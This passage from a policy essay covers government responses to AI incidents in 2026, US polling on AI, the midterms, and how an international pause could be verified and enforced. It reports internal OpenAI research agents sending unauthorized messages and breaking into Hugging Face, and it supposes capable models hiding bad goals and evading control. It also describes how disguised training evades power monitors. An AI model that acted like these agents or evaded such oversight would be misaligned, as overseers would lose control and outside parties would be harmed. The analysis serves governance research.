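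These companies could halt their own work within hours, without a new law, and they knew far more than any official about what had gone wrong. They also risked lawsuits and losing customers. A government faces less pressure to order a pause when the company has already announced one. But OpenAI chose when to resume, and neither of its pauses bound its competitors.

### Incidents that drew little attention

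*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several earlier incidents that should have prepared officials for the break-in. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in a series of attacks. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and the subject was soon forgotten. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about domestic violence victims.

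The attack on Mexico did far more harm than the one on Hugging Face, so the amount of harm cannot explain why American officials reacted so differently. According to the essay, the reactions differed because OpenAI and Anthropic told the public the later incidents mattered, while small security firms reported most of the details of the Mexican one. Other possible reasons are that the victims in Mexico were foreign and that a human criminal had directed the attack, which made it look like a familiar crime committed with a new tool.

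If the essay is right, officials depend on AI companies to tell them which accidents to worry about, but the companies have few legal duties to do so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding requirement to report a near miss in any of the 20 jurisdictions. Civil aviation does much better because, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes, international rules require investigations of near misses and discourage investigators from assigning blame.

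### What happened after the measurements

METR's November analysis is probably the most dramatic measurement so far. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Within hours, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offered a less alarming explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to train larger base models. When it solved the problem around March, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, and the company began using computing power it had been unable to exploit. On this account, the jump was mostly delayed catch-up, and progress would not continue at the same rate.

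A similar objection applies to Anthropic's progress. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's scores sped up in much the same way in late 2025. Nobody credited AI research assistants with the first speedup, because agents were not good enough then, so the second may have come from Anthropic adopting the same technique later.

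To settle either argument, an official would need data that only the companies hold. Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report.

No government has announced a limit on AI research in response to the loss data or the companies' figures on how much of their research AI now does. The responses came from the companies' own scientists. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures to help establish shared safety standards, although the figures would also help competitors judge OpenAI's position. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

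On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. Still, an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. It is too soon to know how governments will respond.

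### Capabilities that alarmed officials before any harm

The Hugging Face break-in led to a Senate investigation, while the loss data have led to nothing comparable. But American officials have also responded to warnings and to evidence of what a model can do. The most forceful American action of the year, the June order that took Fable 5 offline, came a day after a warning about a jailbreak, before anyone had publicly shown that the jailbreak had caused harm. In April, the hacking ability of Mythos Preview had already alarmed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve.

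| Warning in 2026 | Kind | What the company did | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April | Measured capability | Limited access | Emergency meeting, then voluntary tests |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June | Demonstrated capability | Disputed the danger, then blocked the technique | Compulsory limits on access within a day |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Incident | Paused some training | Requests for information and a Senate investigation |
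| Accidents at Anthropic, July–October | Incidents | Cut off internet access in evaluations | Told companies to report incidents |
| OpenAI's loss data, November | Measured progress | Proposed shared limits | No limit on AI research |

Officials reacted most strongly to dangers they could picture. A treasury secretary who learns that a model can break into every major operating system knows at once what that could do to a bank, but can't easily tell from a falling loss curve who might be harmed.

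The ozone layer is an older example of governments acting on a measurement. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in it over Antarctica, and by 1987 governments had agreed to cut production of the chemicals responsible, even though few people could have named anyone the hole had hurt. Agreement was easier because the cause was fairly clear, people understood the threat of skin cancer, diplomats had been working on an agreement for years, and chemical companies could develop substitutes. With automated AI research, there is currently no widely understood threat, diplomats have not spent years on an agreement, and the companies have no substitute except slower research, which they are competing to avoid.

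### Would an intelligence explosion cause an incident in time?

Faster research doesn't directly hurt anyone, so an intelligence explosion could begin without an incident. A company could automate its laboratory and make several years' progress in a few months while its models appeared to behave well. The first public sign might be an astonishing new product, which would probably attract more interest from investors than from regulators.

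There is still good reason to expect accidents. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model, the kind of system that would take part in an intelligence explosion. More agents doing more research with less supervision should create more opportunities for accidents.

But an incident can move governments only if somebody notices it. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorized message on May 12, and a team at the company saw signs of the problem in late May. OpenAI did not recognize how serious it was until July 19 and 20, several days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an attack. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, the public might never have learned of the problem. OpenAI says its improved monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. Such monitoring should prevent some accidents, but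 it could also mean that fewer of them become public.

More capable systems might make fewer visible mistakes even if their goals were worse, because a system that understood its situation would have reason to wait before acting on those goals. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects people to lose control gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. A gradual loss would resemble a pandemic more than an oil spill. DeLeo and colleagues found that Covid-19 dominated the agenda in Congress without meeting the usual definition of a focusing event, and when they wrote, governments had not yet learned much from it about preventing similar disasters.

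Their research also gives some reason for hope, because when indicators worsen fast enough, as they did in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, politicians can react much as they would to a sudden disaster. The indicators of an intelligence explosion would worsen within months, so they might eventually become impossible to ignore, but by then the explosion would be well advanced. Ten weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in and the voluntary Accord. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as it is now, ten weeks would bring almost two years of progress at today's pace.

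*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a shock would lead to a shutdown only if people had already begun to worry about superintelligence. Hawley's use of expert warnings fits that argument. Disputed expert warnings that don't change policy at first may still affect how officials interpret the next accident.

### If officials blame a rival

A focusing event can also push a government to speed up. Sputnik did this because it appeared to reveal a rival's strength. An AI incident could have the same effect if China seemed responsible. In RAND's loss-of-control exercise, players who blamed China for an attack treated it as an act of war. The evidence from real incidents is more mixed. Congress barely reacted when Anthropic identified Chinese state hackers in November 2025, perhaps because governments are used to foreign spies. In June, suspicions about Chinese access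 may have contributed to the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those restrictions did not stop Anthropic from building better models.

An accident inside a Chinese laboratory would be harder to interpret. American officials might take it as proof that nobody can control such systems, or as a sign that a careless rival has a more powerful model than they expected. The second reading would appeal to anyone who already wanted to race. A government would also be slow to learn what had happened, since even OpenAI took days to realize that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. During a military crisis, officials might have to choose a response before they knew whether a foreign government, a criminal or a runaway AI had attacked them.

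### What preset thresholds could change

A government could decide now what it would do if a measurement crossed a certain line, so that it wouldn't have to wait for a disaster or argue during one about whether the situation was serious enough to act on. Such arguments are likely at present. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

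Crossing a published threshold could itself become a focusing event, because it happens on a specific date and everyone can learn of it at once, whereas a smooth curve gives politicians no particular day on which to act. The reason the curve is falling would also matter less. Officials would not have to decide whether METR or its critics had the better explanation of OpenAI's data, because the same limit would apply either way.

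The companies are discussing something similar. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as a series of common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. If progress sped up, companies would reach the limits sooner. At OpenAI's pace before 2026, a limit 0.15 below the current loss would be almost seven years away, but at the pace since February it would be less than one.

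Choosing what to measure is hard. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. A company that reached a limit on loss could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Anthropic also worries that companies would use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

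A limit on how much research AI may do would address the feedback loop more directly but would be harder to define. An AI system that writes code under close human direction and one that chooses its own experiments might use the same number of computer hours. Unless outside auditors could check the figures, whether a company had to stop would also depend on its own reporting.

A threshold can't determine what officials fear most. A president who thought China was a month behind would have the same reasons to keep going after an American company crossed the threshold as before. If the threshold rested only on an executive order, the president could revoke it as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. Congress could make that harder by writing the threshold into law, with a pause that began automatically and could be ended only by a public vote. The president would then need allies to end the pause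 rather than to start it.

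## Whether public opinion can force a slowdown

If voters demanded a law that pauses AI development automatically, Congress would be more likely to pass one. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. How much that matters depends on what they would give up for a slower pace and whether they vote accordingly.

### What Americans tell pollsters

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly, although Trump had called the danger of AI a hoax ten days before the poll began.

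In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on September 30, 2026, 30% of adults wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

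In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys about AI for the website Our World in Data, using only those that recruited people at random. All five found more negative views than positive ones, though small changes in a question can change the answers a good deal. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited.

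Support for regulation looks weaker when people can say they are unsure. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 41% of Americans said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far, while most of the rest were unsure. By contrast, 91% told Quinnipiac that it was important to establish "guardrails," a term that does not specify any particular policy.

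### Does support survive the mention of China?

A few polls mention a downside of going slowly. Quinnipiac asked about slower development and about staying at the forefront of innovation (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). A Fox News poll named China in December 2025 (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025), and another in May 2026 asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

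| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026, adults | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if they slow AI | 86%, 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026, adults | Safety, or staying at the forefront of innovation | 81%, 14% |
| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |
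| Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Coordinate with other countries, or act independently | 51%, 49% |

Mentioning China does not seem to reduce support for caution much. But none of these questions required respondents to accept that China would take the lead. Someone can choose "careful development" because they believe American companies are far enough ahead to be careful without losing the lead. Support would probably fall if pollsters told respondents that China would overtake the United States, and it might fall a long way if the president said so every day.

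The last row of the table shows a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown. Six in ten Democrats favored coordinating with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that the US act independently. Many voters who want caution may therefore dislike the kind of international agreement that would make it safer.

Polls by advocacy groups found even stronger support for restrictions on AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Both groups want stricter rules and chose their own questions, though the independent polls also found support for restrictions. The Future of Life Institute also found that most people expected superhuman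 AI to arrive anyway, and people who think a technology is inevitable have less reason to vote against it.

### Rising fear, mostly on one side

Americans became more pessimistic about AI between 2025 and 2026, though not on every measure. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. The figure was 53% in September, so the summer's accidents and expert warnings did not raise it further. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that general concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, after jumping from 37% in 2021. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years.

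Fear that AI will cause human extinction has risen mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about it grew from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. If fear of AI becomes a mark of party loyalty, a Republican president will lose less support by ignoring it.

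In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which covers 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Canadians, Australians and Britons were also relatively nervous about AI.

Reliable data on Chinese public opinion are scarce. In the 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. But Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and some people may hesitate to criticize a technology that the Communist Party promotes. Public anger can still affect Chinese policy. In December 2022 the government abandoned its strict Covid controls days after protests in several cities, although the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. The government probably could not ignore mass unemployment caused by AI, but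 it faces no visible public pressure over the risk of losing control of AI.

### The midterm elections

Voters can have a strong opinion about AI and still choose candidates for other reasons. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But 16% gave no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 6% for health care and 4% for the economy, which suggests that AI was a less settled issue for voters than those two.

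Voters don't clearly favor either party on the issue. Democrats led Republicans by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac's poll, but AP-NORC, which let people choose "neither," found that 39% trusted neither party and the rest divided fairly evenly. Trump opposes a slowdown, but some Republicans, including Senator Hawley, want much stricter rules. In May, 77% of Republican voters told Fox News that regulation should put the public interest ahead of innovation.

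AI companies and investors tried to influence the November elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The largest, Leading the Future, opposes strict state rules and has backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports regulation.

The AI industry did badly in the 2026 midterms. Candidates favored by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, which White (2026) counts together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to have a result. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost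 in South Carolina*). Democrats won control of Congress, and anger over data centers helped them in important races, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. This shows that the super PACs' money was not enough to elect them, but not that voters punished them for their position on AI, because it was a bad year for Republicans generally. Five weeks before the election, only 34% of voters approved of Trump's performance and Democrats led by 12 points.

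The industry still has some influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, notes that the committees won every race where their candidate was already safe. Those winners will vote on AI bills, and some may be grateful for the support. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the AI committees had changed tactics before the election because of a backlash from both parties, so they may well spend more cleverly next time.

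### When governments follow majorities

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002, comparing the outcomes with the preferences of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and organized interest groups. Once they accounted for the preferences of the other two groups, those of middle-income Americans had almost no effect. They also found a strong bias towards leaving policy as it was. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

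Critics have shown that the first finding is less dramatic than it sounds. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. When the two groups agree, ordinary voters often get what they want even if officials are listening to the rich.

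The bias towards the status quo probably matters more for AI. Development continues unless the government acts, so supporters of a slowdown have to win in both houses of Congress and persuade the president, and opponents can block them at any of these steps. The same bias protected state AI laws in 2025, when the Senate refused to ban them. Public opinion may be more likely to stop Congress from removing rules than to make it write new ones.

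A popular proposal can be weakened before it becomes law, as happened in California. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Polls found majority support, but much of the industry objected and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed a law that relies mostly on transparency. New York then passed a similar law, which requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state limits how capable a model may be.

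The strongest proposal in Congress is the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development. More than two-thirds of about 1,300 likely voters agreed with it in a September poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, according to Common Dreams. An earlier bill by Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing of advanced systems before developers deploy them, which would limit release more than development.

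Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress can still hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his signature. A committee could require companies to disclose how much of their research AI is doing, which would make it harder for officials to say they had received no clear warning.

### Anger about other things

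Many people dislike AI for reasons other than a possible intelligence explosion. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that 70% of respondents to a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. In the same poll, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, and Texas Scorecard lists electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) as leading reasons. Parents and teachers also worry about what chatbots do to children.

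Opposition to data centers could affect an intelligence explosion even if opponents don't intend it. AI research needs computing power for experiments, so a national halt to data center construction would eventually make runaway progress less likely. But companies would keep the chips they already had, and the halt would not stop a feedback loop driven by software improvements alone. Local bans would do even less, because a company can build in another state or abroad.

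Anger over jobs might lead to taxes on automation, limits on layoffs or payments to people who lose work. None of these would necessarily apply to a company whose AI agents do research alongside its staff. A law requiring humans to direct important work might apply, if legislators thought to include AI laboratories. Child safety rules mostly cover products for the public, so they would not restrict internal research.

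These campaigns can still help build a coalition. A politician who wins votes by opposing data centers has less to fear from the industry when a bill on automated research comes up. But a government could satisfy most of these voters with lower electricity bills, help for workers and age checks, while the companies kept automating their research.

### Would a frightened public want restraint or victory?

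People's response would depend on what they feared. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who fears human misuse could want the United States to have the best AI, to defend itself against China. Someone who fears the AI itself would be much less reassured by an American lead.

For now, Americans consider human control of AI more important than competition with China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Republicans cared more about this competition than Democrats did.

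Those priorities could change quickly during a crisis. Sputnik frightened Americans into supporting a faster missile program, and fallout helped turn them against nuclear tests. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz has found that voters often adopt the policies of politicians they already support, rather than choosing politicians for their policies. If an intelligence explosion began and the president blamed China, many of his supporters would probably come to favor speed. Trump's "hoax" posts had a limited effect, since most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast. But he was denying a danger, and naming an enemy might be more persuasive.

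### A public that doesn't know

Voters cannot respond to an intelligence explosion they have not heard about. A company could automate its research in private, and a government project would probably be secret from the start. Americans learned about the Manhattan Project only after the government had used the bomb. Even an intelligence explosion that took a year and a half could fit between two congressional elections.

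California's law addresses part of this problem. The largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, such as a model evading its developer's control. The state can keep these summaries from the public. The law also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it doesn't give them the same protection if they tell a newspaper. If the federal government had classified the work, an employee who told the public could go to prison.

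## What would let rivals hold back together

If Congress forced American companies to pause, officials would still not know whether China would pause too, a question Vice President Vance could not answer. The two governments could agree to pause together, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying, which states have rarely managed with weapons.

### Why arms control is rare

An arms race costs both sides money and may leave the balance of power unchanged, so rivals ought to prefer an agreement. They seldom make one, apparently because there is often no way to reveal cheating without exposing too many secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could prove it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere, but those inspectors would also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

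Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so a thorough inspection would have helped his enemies. American officials thought he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, because those limits would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere," then realized it could not accept the same inspections itself. The two sides agreed on a treaty after American officials devised a sensor for a missile factory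 that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

Coe and Vaynman also work out how good the checking has to be. If we ignore a small discount for delay, a state will keep an agreement that relies on spying alone if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the most the state could gain by complying, G is its gain from a successful program, and k is what the program costs. Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret program has a 10% chance of success per period, a 39% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 20%, it takes a 94% chance of detection. At 25%, even certain detection wouldn't deter the program, because the cheater might win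 before anyone could respond.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a cheater can achieve little before its rival reacts. That was reasonable for battleships, which took years to build. During an intelligence explosion, a cheater might make a year's progress in weeks, so an agreement would be much easier to enforce if the two sides made it before AI research was fully automated.

### What inspectors could count

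Chips are the best thing to count, because few companies can make them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the specialized memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think inspectors could therefore track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center.

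Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but located the buildings for only 15% of them. Satellites reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to become impossible, as better methods let a cheater do more with fewer chips.

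Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied ways to check how a country uses thousands of chips over several months. They think governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. The technical methods need much more research before they would stop a determined state, but whistleblower programs and interviews could start now.

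| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips going astray | Feasible now | Misses chips already sold |
| Satellite images | Large data centers | In use | May miss sites below 10 megawatts |
| On-site inspections | Which chips are there and whether they are running | Usable now | Intrusive, and inspectors can't be everywhere |
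| Power sensors | Secret training runs | Experimental | A cheater can disguise training, at a cost |
| Taps on data center networks | Work that the owner did not declare | In design | Useless for chips nobody knows about |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been doing | Needs research | Rivals may not trust the chipmaker |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation | Ready now | Depends on the loyalty of those involved |
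| Spying | Any violation | In use | Hard to prove to others |

The power sensors have had some promising tests. Training a model produces a regular rhythm in a data center's electricity use, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise evaded detection for a day about one time in seven, but it required 93% more computing power to train an equally good model. Like the sensor at the missile factory, such a detector could let inspectors check whether training is under way without showing them the model. However, it is designed to detect training, so it might miss a thousand AI agents planning the next experiment.

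*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that both governments could later compare the record with what the owner had declared.

Governments could test some of these methods before a treaty by checking where exported chips end up, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests. Some hardware controls might go further than checking. The Future of Life Institute says it has built prototype kill switches for AI chips, and its *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Trump said in April 2026 that "there should be" a kill switch for AI.

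For now, a complete halt would be easier to check than a slowdown. An inspector can see that a data center has no power, but needs far better tools to tell permitted work from forbidden research. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore gather nearly all AI chips into monitored sites and turn off any that were unsafe to use. It presents this as the only feasible option short of destroying the chips. Governments would probably prefer a partial slowdown, but the tools to verify one do not exist yet.

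### The secrets in a data center

Openness conflicts with security in AI too. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, whereas one who saw the plans for a missile still had to build it. China might also worry, as the British Admiralty did, that inspectors would expose a weakness, in this case how few good chips it had.

A state takeover of AI development would probably make inspections harder. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian sites, which hold fewer military secrets. If the Pentagon moved frontier research onto its bases, the government could promise that all American developers would stop, but it would be much less willing to let Chinese inspectors confirm that they had.

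A neutral monitor could ease the problem by reporting only whether each side was complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and they have some reason not to, because the CIA reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to help people plotting against Saddam Hussein.

### What inspectors could not count

Inspectors would find it much harder to check whether someone was inventing better methods, because that can take only a few chips and nobody knows how to find every small group of chips in the world. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop.

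Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need enough chips to attract attention. The people who can advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that if governments made such research a crime, effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law.

Automation weakens this reassurance, because a cheater could run copies of an AI researcher on hidden chips, and the copies would not leak the project to journalists. But running millions of AI researchers would take enormous computing power, so if inspectors controlled the large data centers, a hidden project would have to work with far fewer. It could still discover more efficient methods, each of which would let it do more with the same chips.

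Inspectors in declared data centers could monitor what AI agents were working on and test new models for unexplained improvements. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people. Inspectors could also work permanently inside the leading companies, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These checks may not keep working as AI improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand a cheater with highly capable AI.

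### Threats of sabotage

Rivals might also hold back without an agreement if each could wreck the other's most dangerous project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw its rival trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project from inside, hack its data centers or, at worst, bomb them. If both sides expected this, neither would have much reason to start such a project.

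Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state must act before its rival succeeds, based on what its spies think is happening inside a company. If it waits for certainty, it may be too late, but if it strikes early, it may start a war over an ordinary product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about such escalation, and add that deterrence could become unstable if projects protected themselves against cyberattacks, since a rival might then have only military options left. In the Intelligence Rising games, the possibility of attack did not always deter the leader, which is some evidence for this fear.

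Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they are not recommending attacks. They think states already have the means and motive to threaten each other's projects, and that governments should keep this situation stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, since they consider carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing.

Sabotage looks more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. An agreement could define which projects were forbidden, and inspections could show whether anyone was building one. A country would then be less likely to threaten to destroy a data center because of a misunderstanding. *AI 2040* includes a version of this idea, in which each country can destroy the other's new data centers.

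### How large a lead helps

A government in the lead can pause without falling behind, but how long it can pause depends on how fast its rival is moving. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, which was roughly Kokotajlo's estimate in August 2026. If China keeps its present pace, American companies could stop for six months before China drew level. If Chinese research has sped up tenfold, China would cover the same ground in about 18 days. A lead is therefore most useful to a cautious government before its rival has automated AI research.

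A large lead also makes it tempting to press on. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, American leaders reject a pause because they are winning. The strength of this temptation depends on what leaders expect from winning, but nobody knows what winning would bring. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about where AI that keeps improving itself would lead.

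The follower may welcome an agreement because it would otherwise lose, but it is also tempted to cheat, since even a slow secret program gains ground once the leader stops. A leader that is far ahead has time to discover the program and restart its own, while one that is two weeks ahead would have to detect it almost immediately. But the follower has to worry that a leader far ahead could break the agreement and win before anyone could react. When the lead is large, the follower's compliance therefore needs less checking and the leader's needs more.

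The size of the American lead also makes terms hard to agree on. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN report described in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If the two countries agreed on an equal limit at China's level, the United States would have to switch off four-fifths of that computing power. If they kept the present ratio, China would have to accept staying behind permanently. The 1922 naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five of America's, and Japan abandoned the limits in the 1930s.

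### Sharing the gains

China would have more reason to accept a smaller share of computing power if it were sure of a large share of what AI produced. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when the total gain is vast, a guaranteed share is better than a gamble for all of it. The argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that the first trillion dollars improves people's lives more than the hundredth.

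An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose two states each have an income of 1, an intelligence explosion would raise their combined income to 200, and each state values income by its logarithm, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same. Sharing equally gives each state an income of 100, which is worth 2. Winning everything gives an income of 200, worth only 2.3, while the loser stays at 1, worth 0. A state should therefore gamble on winning everything only if its chance of success is above 87%. If the explosion would raise their combined income only to 4, a chance above 50% would be enough. A bigger prize makes sharing more attractive in this example, whereas in the race models it usually makes restraint harder.

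The argument is much stronger for wealth than for power. A government that wants to dominate its rival, or fears its rival wants to dominate it, would not be much reassured by becoming a hundred times richer. It may also doubt that the winner would share once nobody could force it to. Money also doesn't guarantee that a government's own system will survive, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising thought an agreement must guarantee that.

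*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. While both governments think they might lose, each has reason to agree to share power as insurance, but once one of them is clearly winning, it has much less to gain. The two governments could make their promises harder to break by giving each other shares in AI companies.

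### Governments outside the race

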